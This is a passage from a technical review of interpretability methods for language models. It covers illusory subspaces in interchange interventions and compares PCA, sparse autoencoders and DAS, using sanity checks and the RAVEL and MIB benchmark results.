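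By the same arithmetic, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, so the test ranks the wrong direction higher. This calculation doesn't rescale the remainder, but Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1 before the swap. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss of effect larger, but in this network it removes the loss, and both directions give exactly 5. This happens because the output depends on the hidden values only through the direction (0, 2, 1), and every remainder points along it. So the test can't identify the genuine direction here, with or without rescaling. In GPT-2, the MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so remainders can point in different directions, which gives the test more information.

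Researchers also disagree about which parts of a model are real units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden values makes the illusory direction take the place of the genuine one. Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways, and they see no reason to call either copy an illusion. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real model the rotation would have to mix values from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, which seem to do different jobs. They also doubt that models often contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly, but they don't claim to have ruled this out for any particular layer.

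### How far the illusion reaches PCA and SAEs

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the illusion for directions that an optimiser had fitted to the model's output. PCA doesn't use the output, and it gives some protection against the illusion because a dormant direction has little variance across the task's inputs. If a dormant direction has variance s, its inner product with a principal component of variance λ is at most √(s/λ). The inner product is therefore at most 0.1 when the dormant direction has 1% of the component's variance, compared with 0.71 in the illusory mixture. In the toy network, the first principal component is (1, 0, 1)/√2, and swapping it produces h_c exactly.

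The protection is weak for trailing components, where λ is small. It also depends on the data used to fit PCA. A direction that is constant across prompts about cities may vary widely in general text, so a leading component fitted to general text could include it.

An SAE seems more exposed to this problem, because the encoder can read a latent's value from one direction in the activation while the decoder writes it back along another. A latent could therefore read from a disconnected direction and write to a dormant one. Training should discourage this, since writing along a direction in which real activations don't vary makes the reconstruction worse. But researchers usually train SAEs on general text, where a direction that is dormant in the task may vary, so it may still form part of a decoder direction.

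Choosing which components or latents to swap can make the result depend on the output again. A learned binary mask, for example, is trained on interventions to keep the coordinates whose exchange gives the expected output. In the two-concept example, when the output depended only on concept 2, swapping the first principal component lowered the output and swapping the second raised it by the same amount. A mask trained to raise the output would keep the second component and discard the first. The second component would then appear to control the output, even though the output is the same for both inputs. A mask can't rotate its coordinates as DAS can, which limits how well it can exploit such cancellations, but with 4,096 components or 16,384 latents to choose from, it may still find many.

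### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

PCA and DAS both use linear maps to convert an activation into coordinates. If concepts can be encoded in curved or otherwise non-linear ways, it seems natural to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction on the map, interchange interventions can't tell one hypothesis from another. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

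- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer gives different activations to different inputs, so no information is lost.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The result holds because the map can work as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so an invertible map can relabel activations to make a chosen coordinate hold whatever value the algorithm assigns to a variable. After a swap, the inverse map can send the new combination of coordinates to an activation that produces the required output. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

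Sutter and colleagues found that optimisers can learn such maps in practice. They tested the hypothesis that Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters compute the order of the names as an intermediate step in the same name-completion task. With non-linear maps, randomly initialised models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even though an untrained model has learned no such step. The two smallest models also aligned with the hypothesis, although they can't do the task even after training.

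For the 410-million-parameter model, by contrast, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task during training, and came close to 100% only at the end. The flexible maps had low accuracy when the training and test sentences had no names in common, so they had not learned a general procedure for finding name order. The theorem does not cover whether an optimiser can learn a map from limited data or whether the map will generalise.

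The theorem doesn't directly apply to PCA or SAEs. A PCA map is a rotation, which is linear. An SAE's encoder is non-linear, but it is fixed before any intervention, and its training doesn't use the output the researcher wants. Fine-tuning the encoder on intervention results would reintroduce the danger.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses DAS and makes a similar defence in response to Sutter and colleagues. It keeps the map linear and reports only how far the learned subspace outperforms random subspaces and a baseline splice. Linearity alone would not be enough, because the toy network's illusory direction is also linear. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

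### Edits that leave the natural range of activations

The illusory swap in the toy network sets the second hidden value to 2, which no input could do. Many ordinary edits also produce activations unlike any that the model computes by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates must eventually produce a point outside the region that the activations fill, for almost any shape of region. Suppose the region is a disc of radius 1. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of the second point with the second coordinate of the first gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The only exception is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. The same argument applies to a PCA swap, which exchanges coordinates along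 rotated axes.

Grant and colleagues also measured the shift in real models. They compared natural activations with activations altered in three ways: adding a mean difference between two classes, substituting SAE reconstructions, and swapping DAS subspaces. All three interventions moved the distribution by more than the natural baseline. The SAE result concerns whole reconstructions, so it applies most directly to edits that drop the reconstruction error.

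An edit that moves activations outside their natural range can be harmless. The computation is unaffected if later layers don't depend on the displacement, or if they depend only on the sign of a coordinate and the edit doesn't change that sign. The edit becomes a problem when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs to a small network, two in class A and two in class B. The network outputs "A" if any of three hidden units is active. One of these units computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 and outputs zero unless the result is positive. This unit is inactive on all four inputs.

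The researcher now adds the mean difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class-B activation, (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The normally silent unit now has a value of 0.5, the other two units are silent, and the network answers "A". The answer matches the hypothesis, but the network never reaches it this way on a real input.

It is hard to tell how often this happens in an ordinary language model because we don't know which of its pathways are natural. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. These pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt and could activate only under an intervention. Switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them.

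DAS readily used the planted pathways. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", the researchers trained DAS on models with pathways that drove individual units outside their normal range. In 81–100% of its successful swaps, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the model's margin between the two answers. Another version of DAS could use neither the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model nor the 32 leading principal components, but it still succeeded, mostly through planted pathways.

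Checking how far an edited activation lies from natural ones may not catch such cases. On the same task, two common distance measures did worse than guessing in all four models, because the swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful swaps. A small edit in the right direction can evidently activate a hidden pathway.

These experiments show what an optimiser does when a hidden pathway is available, but they don't measure how common such pathways are. Liu and Chen also examined unmodified models, and found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the restricted DAS's successes on a subject–verb agreement task did. These rates could be underestimates, because the check is unreliable when every unit stays within its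 usual range and only the combination is unnatural. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference between Qwen and Pythia. Pythia-6.9B is about as large as Qwen2.5-7B, yet none of the restricted DAS's 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B relied on such units when it had to avoid a single component.

### A subspace that the model uses under the wrong name

An intervention can also work through the model's normal computation and still mislead, because the researcher has mislabelled what the subspace contains. For example, *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) applied DAS to three instruction-tuned language models that had to judge whether arithmetic statements were correct. DAS found a subspace that could steer the models from wrong answers towards right ones and that looked like a representation of arithmetic truth.

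The researchers then trained two probes on the subspace and tested them on new samples. The probe for whether the statement was true performed at chance, while the probe for the model's answer was perfectly accurate. Suppose a model accepts the false statement "7 + 5 = 13", so that the subspace represents the answer "true". Swapping in the value from a statement that the model rejects changes the answer to "false", which is correct, so the swap succeeds even though the subspace contains nothing about arithmetic.

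When a model is usually right, its answers match the truth on most examples, so only its mistakes can distinguish the two. The probe results suggest that the model's answers and the truth were nearly unrelated in the new samples. If the model had usually been right there, a subspace that perfectly revealed its answers would also have revealed the truth at better than chance. The study also found that chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, corrected the models' mistakes by bypassing the subspace.

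Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found a similar confusion in a task with a known formula. They trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a simple comparison. DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. When Li and colleagues grouped the inputs by which swaps worked, most of the successes came from inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C. A subspace that tracked only C could therefore appear to represent the answer on most of the data, and the score of 0.78 did not show which part was missing.

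If truth and the model's answer are correlated in the prompts, a principal component or SAE latent that tracks one will look as if it tracks the other. This error doesn't come from optimisation, so using PCA or an SAE doesn't prevent it.

### What this means for sufficiency, necessity and specificity

Even if all of these arguments are right, the edit did change the output. This shows that editing the direction is sufficient to change the output, but the subspace illusion undermines the inference that the model uses the direction. The illusion also affects evidence of necessity. In the toy network, setting the illusory direction to zero changes the base activation from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output from 1 to 0, as though the network had lost its only copy of the input. Swaps and ablations would therefore agree, and a researcher who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the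 network uses the direction.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that sufficiency evidence has no value when the map is flexible enough and was trained on the output. The theorem can also undermine evidence of specificity. It covers any algorithm for the task, including one that stores a city's continent and its language in separate variables, so a flexible map could appear to separate the two in a model that doesn't.

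Off-distribution edits weaken all three claims. A swap may succeed, or an ablation may do damage, through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. An edit can also seem specific because it leaves the answers to every control prompt unchanged, yet still alter the answer in an untested context. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes and note that ruling them out would mean testing every possible context.

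The arithmetic study is consistent with sufficiency, and the models did use the subspace when they answered directly. But the study undermines specificity, because the subspace carried the model's answer rather than the truth of the statement. The chain-of-thought result also counts against necessity, since the models could reach correct answers without the subspace.

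## Tests where the right answer is known

We have no list of the concepts a language model has, so when an edit to a latent or a principal component fails, it is hard to tell whether the method missed the concept or the model never had it. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a setting where they know at least part of the answer, such as artificial data with planted concepts or a network with random weights that has learned nothing. Only two of the studies in this section included PCA, so we have to infer how it would have done in the others.

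### A supervised dictionary as a yardstick

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, returned to GPT-2 Small's name-completion task. They described each prompt by three attributes: the correct name, the repeated name, and the order in which the two first appear. For each value of each attribute, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximately

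a ≈ overall average + v(correct name) + v(repeated name) + v(order)

This dictionary has the same form as an SAE's, except that each vector always appears at the same strength. To change the correct name from Mary to John, the researcher subtracts the Mary vector and adds the John vector. An edit counts as accurate if it leads the model to predict the same token as the activation from a real prompt that differs only in that attribute.

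The researchers compared SAEs against this dictionary in three respects. To test approximation, they replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name remained. They also kept only the average and the reconstruction error to check whether the error still contained information about the task.

To test control, the researchers searched for the latents whose removal or addition would bring an activation closest to the counterfactual. In the main test, they let only two latents change. An SAE could pass this test without separating the attributes. With about 100,000 latents, it could assign one to every combination of names and order, so exchanging a single latent would overwrite all three attributes. They therefore also recorded how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed.

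SAEs trained on prompts from the task approximated the activations well, unlike those trained on general web text. When used to control the model, the simplest SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, and those trained on web text did worse still. Two newer designs, gated and TopK SAEs, were competitive with the supervised dictionary when trained on the task, most clearly when the researchers could pick the best latents for each edit. An SAE whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse, so training had found useful directions.

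The TopK result depended on knowing that the task had three attributes, because the researchers set the number of active latents per activation to match. Nobody would know that number for an unfamiliar task. A smaller experiment with a 33-million-parameter model suggests that a better SAE design doesn't make up for general training data. The prompts described a child who loves an animal and a sport, and the TopK SAEs were trained on the same general collection of stories as the model. Changing as many as eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised edit.

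The third test was whether the latents had clear meanings. Many did, but Makelov and colleagues also found two recurring faults. One was over-splitting. Name order has only two values, yet the SAEs often divided it among ten or more latents, each active on a small group of prompts with no evident common meaning. The splits were more alike across random seeds and training sets than chance would predict, so overfitting doesn't fully explain them. They reproduced the effect with artificial activations drawn from two round clouds, one for each value of a binary attribute. Even with unlimited data, an SAE with enough latents reached a lower training loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cloud, so the training objective itself can favour splitting.

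The other fault was occlusion. At one attention head, the correct name and the repeated name affected the output about equally, but the vectors for correct names were slightly longer. The SAEs found latents for up to 85% of the correct names and at most 10% of the repeated ones. When the researchers shrank the vectors for correct names, the SAEs found more latents for repeated names.

This study did not test PCA, but we can calculate what it would do with the two clouds. If d is the vector between their centres and σ² is the variance within each cloud, the covariance matrix is

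σ²I + ddᵀ/4

With enough data, the first principal component points exactly along d, the direction that separates the two values, so PCA avoids the over-splitting. Names should be harder because the vectors for 216 names can span up to 215 directions. No single component is likely to represent "Mary", so a researcher would have to swap a whole subspace. If correct and repeated names share directions, that swap would change both. PCA would also represent the attribute with the longer vectors in earlier components and the other attribute in later ones, instead of leaving it out.

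Even in this study, the researchers partly chose the "known" answer. They selected the three attributes because earlier work had traced the model's mechanism to them, and they acknowledge that the split latents might belong to an optimal sparse description of the activations. A low score can therefore mean that the model divides the task differently than the researchers did.

### Planted features

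Artificial data removes this ambiguity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set the average number of active latents to the correct value.

When every planted feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents across a batch instead of for each activation, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. TopK then recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction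 is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

The experiment did not include PCA, which should do even worse here. PCA returns only 100 components in this space, so it could match at most about 3% of the planted features. It would probably match almost none, because hundreds of overlapping features contribute to the variance in every direction.

A good score on such data would not show that SAEs find natural concepts, because the data are built to follow the superposition hypothesis. Their features are independent and have one direction each, whereas natural concepts can be correlated, nested or spread over several dimensions. A bad score would not be conclusive either. These activations have one active feature for every five dimensions, while the Gemma-2-2B SAE described earlier has about 80 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 29. If the model's own features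 are about that sparse, they should be easier to separate than the planted ones.

### When concepts occur together

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how correlations between concepts in the training data affect SAEs. They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 English sentences with known values of four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained SAEs on versions of this data in which the correlation between positive sentiment and science ranged from 0 to 1. They did not change the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and the test sentences had no built-in correlations.

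For each concept value, the researchers found the latent that tracked it best in the training data and measured how well that latent tracked the value in the test data. Probes trained on the labels did much better than any SAE. The probes and one SAE design held steady until the correlation reached about 0.5, beyond which most methods, including the probes, got worse. An SAE trained on differences between pairs of sentences held steady until the correlation was complete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that no unsupervised method based on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together unless it makes additional assumptions.

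Most latents responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents. Mueller and colleagues tested whether steering a latent would change only the concept it responded to. For each concept value, they chose the latent with the largest estimated effect and set it to five times its maximum. They kept the reconstruction error and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept.

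The target concept became stronger, as expected, but many unrelated concepts also became stronger or weaker. The researchers defined selectivity as the change in the target divided by the total change in the values of the other concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve reported conditions. At 0.25, the other seven to nine values together changed four times as much as the target, so each changed about half as much as the target on average.

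Although the SAEs recovered the concepts independently, steering any one latent changed several of them. Correlation in the training data was not the main cause, since SAEs trained at a correlation of 0.1 were hardly more selective than those trained at 0.9. The latents also did not seem to interfere with each other, because steering two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

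Some of this spillover may come from the strength of the edit, since five times the maximum is far outside the natural range. The sentences were also formulaic, and the researchers measured probe outputs instead of the text the models wrote. Still, probes could separate all four concepts in the unedited activations, so the models represented them separably.

The tests did not include PCA, and I expect correlation to affect it differently. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and the first has four times the variance of the second. At a correlation of 0.1, moving an activation along the first principal component changes the second concept by 0.07 for each unit of change in the first. This rises to 0.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.47 at 0.9. If the two variances are equal, the component changes both concepts equally at any positive correlation. PCA should therefore mix concepts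 as soon as they are correlated, even at correlations below 0.5. A subspace containing both components would capture both concepts, but swapping the activation's values in it would change both.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research is vulnerable to similar errors, and its opening example uses PCA.

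The example runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers, and correlates each principal component at each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations are significant at the 5% level, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple tests, which would probably eliminate these correlations. Anyone who searches the 4,096 components of a Llama2-7B activation for one that tracks a concept runs the same risk, because about 200 would pass a 5% test by chance.

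Correction doesn't help when the signal is real but training did not create it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies, using

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 random copies of the model, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Probes for sentiment did much better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but they weren't significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words themselves, and a probe can use it.

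Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled latent and then used it to judge where in a text the latent was active. In many settings, the descriptions predicted activity about as well for random models as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. They did little better than chance when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, so the SAEs needed some consistent structure in the input.

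Latents in random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens at deeper layers. A latent for the word "Paris" could therefore come from a network that has learned nothing. A latent for European cities would be better evidence of learning, since nothing in a fully random network connects Paris with Rome. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find something extra in trained models, but claim that these scores don't reveal it.

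They did not test PCA, but PCA alone should also fail to distinguish the two kinds of model, because it returns components for any data, including noise. If a random layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the covariance changes from Σ to WΣWᵀ, so differences between words still produce variance that PCA will find.

These checks test whether information can be read from a model, not whether the model uses it. A random language model has no sensible answers for an intervention to change, so Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random. They then edited facts about cities in Gemma-2-2B and scored each SAE by how often the target fact changed and the other facts did not. Ordinary BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72–0.74 with the higher numbers of active latents. SAEs with completely random decoder directions scored 0.57–0.62, and SAEs whose decoder directions had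 to stay close to random starting points scored up to 0.78.

The last result is less damning than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. That lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to learn a good deal. But the score for completely random directions is harder to dismiss. In the name-completion task, random directions had done much worse than trained ones. The two tasks probably differ because the name-completion edits could change only two latents, while the city edits used a learned mask that could combine many of 73,728. With such a mask, almost any large set of directions may be enough to produce a useful edit. A test that learns a mask over principal components would need the same control, with random perpendicular directions in place of the components.

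Random controls also don't remove the problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination. A network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can all pass an intervention test. The paper recommends a wider range of interventions and describes swaps as better than ablations at telling explanations apart, though a high score for one explanation still doesn't rule out another.

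### The case for stable features

Another reason to distrust SAEs is that their latents depend on how researchers train them. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn partly different latents, and a broad latent in a small SAE can split into narrower ones in a larger SAE. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that this variation is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atoms.

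Their theory assumes that every activation is a sum of a few atoms, each with its own direction and a non-negative strength, and that the activation contains enough information to recover those strengths. Number the M atoms from most to least common, and let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active. The main theorem states that an SAE with m latents recovers atom i if

p_i ≥ C × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M)

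C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The sum covers the atoms left over if the SAE's m latents represent the m most common ones. As m grows, the sum shrinks and more atoms meet the condition, so larger SAEs recover more atoms, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak. If p_i is proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to the square root of m, although SAEs recovered many more in simulations.

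An example shows why an SAE would learn atoms instead of mixtures. Using one latent for "European capital" saves a latent as long as every European city in the data is a capital. Once the data include Milan, the SAE needs another latent to cancel the "capital" part, and using separate latents for "European" and "capital" becomes sparser.

The theorem requires that no atom always appears with another, although a second theorem covers nested concepts. The SAE must also allow a suitable number of active latents and reconstruct the activations nearly as well as possible. The planted-feature experiment suggests that training can fail to produce such a good reconstruction. A dictionary of all 3,200 planted directions could have reconstructed those activations almost exactly, but three of the four designs left about a third of the variance unexplained.

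Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two embedding models, which convert a text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and counted two decoder directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. In one case of splitting, a latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the SAE grew, then recovered at larger sizes. The drop in accuracy disappeared when the researchers allowed more latents to be active in the smaller SAEs, so at least some splitting may come from limiting the number of active latents too strictly.

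They also trained SAEs on different collections of text, this time with PCA for comparison. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. The figure was at most 15% for principal components, with a median of 1%. This is good evidence that SAE directions depend less on the training data than individual principal components do. It doesn't show that any model uses them, because the study made no interventions, and a latent for a common word would be stable whether or not the model used it.

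The comparison is also less relevant to PCA subspaces than to single components. When several components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them within almost the same subspace. None of the new components would then match the original ones, but swapping the whole subspace would have almost the same effect as before.

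## Benchmarks that swap concepts between inputs

A direction can be stable without affecting the model's output, so the most direct comparisons of PCA with SAEs come from benchmarks that use interventions. RAVEL and MIB each apply both methods to the same language model, swap a concept between two inputs, and count how often the model gives the expected answer. In RAVEL, the SAE scored nine points higher than PCA. In MIB, each method did better on some tasks, and selecting from the activation's own coordinates, without PCA or an SAE, generally did at least as well as either.

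### How RAVEL scores a swap

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL from five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has four to six attributes. For a city, these are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. They kept only the entities and prompts that Llama2-7B handled best. This left 2,800 entities, and the model's accuracy was 94–97% before any edit. They tested each method on entities held out from training and, separately, on held-out prompts. The scores below are for held-out entities unless the text says otherwise.

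Each trial is a swap like the earlier one from Tokyo to Paris, though the counterfactual prompt may also ask a question about its entity. If the researcher has selected a component for "continent", RAVEL scores the swap in two ways:

- The Cause score is the share of swaps after which the model gives Tokyo's continent when the prompt asks for the continent.
- The Iso score is the share of swaps after which the model still gives Paris's value when the prompt asks for something else, such as the language. It is an average over all the other attributes.

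The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso.

### Classifiers, masks and learned subspaces

PCA and SAE coordinates come without labels, so the researchers needed a rule for choosing which ones to swap. For both methods, they trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the coordinates, using an L1 penalty to push most of its weights to zero. They then swapped the coordinates whose weights exceeded a threshold. A stronger penalty selects fewer coordinates, and they chose the strength with the best overall score on held-out data. Like a probe, this rule finds coordinates that predict the attribute but doesn't check whether the model uses them.

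Two other methods in RAVEL learn from the interventions themselves. Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which coordinates to swap. Each coordinate has a trainable number m, which a sigmoid function converts into a share s between 0 and 1:

h′ = (1 − s) ∘ h_b + s ∘ h_c, where s = sigmoid(m/T)

The symbol ∘ means that each coordinate has its own share. Training adjusts m to make the counterfactual's answer more likely, with a penalty that keeps the number of swapped coordinates small. Lowering the temperature T during training pushes each share towards 0 or 1, so that each coordinate takes either the old value or the new one. In RAVEL, the mask applies to the activation's original 4,096 coordinates.

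DAS also learns its directions. It swaps a subspace with the same formula as PCA, but training chooses perpendicular directions that make the counterfactual's answer more likely. The subspaces tested had 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions. Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause, so its training objective doesn't penalize changing the language along with the continent. Multi-task DAS adds a second term to the objective, which favors subspaces that leave the answers for other attributes unchanged.

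| Method in RAVEL | How it chooses what to swap | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Swaps everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DBM on original coordinates | Trained on interventions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | Trained on interventions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Trained on interventions, including controls | 60.1 | 65.6 |

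Huang and colleagues conclude that methods trained on counterfactual answers perform well and that unsupervised methods perform poorly. The table supports this broad ranking, but the nine-point gap between PCA and the SAE is harder to interpret.

### Why doing nothing scores almost 50

Consider an edit that leaves the activation exactly as it was. Paris stays in Europe, so its Cause score is 0. The answers to the control questions don't change either, so its Iso score equals the model's normal accuracy, which was 97.1% for cities. Its overall score is therefore

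(0 + 97.1) / 2 ≈ 48.6

Using the accuracies for all five entity types gives an average of about 47.7. Doing nothing scores a little higher if some test pairs share an attribute value, because the new answer for those pairs is the same as the old one.

The SAE scored 48.6, only about one point above this baseline, and 46.8 on unseen prompts, about one point below it. PCA scored 39.5, eight points below the baseline, so its swaps did worse than making no swap at all.

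An edit that perfectly replaced one entity with another would also score about 50, with a Cause score of 100 and an Iso score near 0. In practice, full replacement scored only 40.5, probably because the entity's other tokens keep some of the old information. Only a score clearly above 50 is evidence that a method can separate one attribute from the others.

The results for cities show that the two methods fail in different ways.

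| City attribute | PCA: Iso | PCA: Cause | SAE: Iso | SAE: Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 32.7 | 45.2 | 82.5 | 15.2 |
| Country | 36.3 | 58.6 | 40.4 | 70.0 |
| Language | 34.2 | 33.3 | 91.8 | 5.0 |
| Latitude | 32.7 | 44.2 | 92.1 | 17.4 |
| Longitude | 39.3 | 35.4 | 93.3 | 21.2 |
| Time zone | 36.0 | 36.6 | 91.1 | 13.6 |
| Average | 35.2 | 42.2 | 81.9 | 23.7 |

For language, the SAE swap produced the new answer only 5% of the time and left the control answers unchanged 92% of the time. The average of the two, 48.4, is almost the same as the score for no intervention. PCA swaps produced the new language far more often, but they also changed about two-thirds of the control answers.

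Tuning explains part of this pattern. The researchers chose the selection with the best overall score, so when no set of latents separated an attribute well, an edit that changed almost nothing could score best. SAEs can easily make such an edit because most of the selected latents are inactive for any two cities. PCA had no similarly small edit, because the classifier tended to pick the leading components whatever the penalty, and swapping those changes the activation a great deal. For most attributes, the largest PCA selection scored best, so tuning pushed PCA towards full replacement.

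PCA most clearly resembles full replacement on verbs. Swapping the components for "past tense" gave the new verb's past tense 95.3% of the time, but the other attributes survived only 4.6% of the time, so the swap essentially replaced one verb with another. On the same attribute, multi-task DAS, the best method overall, usually preserved the other attributes (an Iso score of 88.4) but almost never changed the past tense to the new verb's (a Cause score of 1.2). Even a method trained on interventions may learn to change almost nothing if that raises its score.

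Using the harmonic mean, 2 × Cause × Iso / (Cause + Iso), instead of the ordinary average would reverse the ranking. An edit that does nothing then scores 0. Averaged over the six city attributes, the harmonic mean is about 38 for PCA and 29 for the SAE. This comparison is also unfair, because the researchers tuned both methods for the ordinary average, and the SAE would probably have selected more latents under another rule. Still, the SAE's lead depends on how the benchmark weighs changing the target attribute against leaving the others unchanged.

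Some of the SAE's advantage is real, though. For country, where both methods made large changes, the SAE scored higher on both measures. Its best result was for the gender of Nobel laureates, which it changed in 63.7% of swaps while preserving 71.3% of the other answers. PCA changed gender in 81.0% of swaps but preserved 4.3% of the other answers. The overall score exceeded 50 for nine of the 23 attributes with the SAE, one with PCA and 17 with DAS.

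The results also support the earlier warning that a perfect score may be unattainable. When DAS swapped a city's continent, the time zone also changed in 62% of cases. Time-zone names usually begin with a continent, as "Asia/Shanghai" does, so the two answers partly overlap. All five supervised methods also had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. This shared difficulty suggests that Llama2-7B itself doesn't store these pairs separately.

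### MIB gives both methods a learned mask

In MIB, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues changed the selection rule by training one DBM mask over the principal components, another over the latents of public SAEs, and a third over the activation's original coordinates. They trained all three masks using interventions, so the comparison depends less on whether a linear classifier picks useful coordinates.

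The benchmark starts from a causal model, a simple description of the steps by which a language model might reach an answer. A method must find where the language model stores one variable from that description. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the language model's answer matches the causal model's prediction after the variable's value is replaced with its value from another input. The tasks include three city attributes from RAVEL, two-digit addition and multiple-choice questions.

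In the addition task, the variable is whether to carry a one. The sum of 13 and 25 is 38 with no carry, so swapping in a carry from another sum should produce 48. In the simple multiple-choice task, MCQA, a prompt states that a box is brown, asks for its colour, and lists four colours under the letters A to D. If brown comes last, the position variable is "fourth" and the answer variable is the letter "D". A counterfactual prompt that labels its options differently can distinguish the two variables. Swapping in its position should make the model output the letter at that position in the base prompt, while swapping in its answer should make the model output the counterfactual's letter.

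*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists MIB's scores next to those from a later competition. Each cell below gives the accuracy at the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets.

| Variable | Model | PCA | SAE | Original coordinates | Full replacement | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma-2 | 70 (63) | 72 (64) | 71 (66) | 62 (48) | 85 (75) |
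| Continent | Llama-3.1 | 74 (62) | 72 (64) | 80 (68) | 62 (53) | 83 (75) |
| Country | Gemma-2 | 53 (47) | 56 (49) | 65 (53) | 57 (49) | 67 (57) |
| Country | Llama-3.1 | 54 (48) | 57 (50) | 59 (53) | 53 (47) | 64 (58) |
| Language | Gemma-2 | 56 (50) | 59 (53) | 58 (54) | 56 (45) | 70 (62) |
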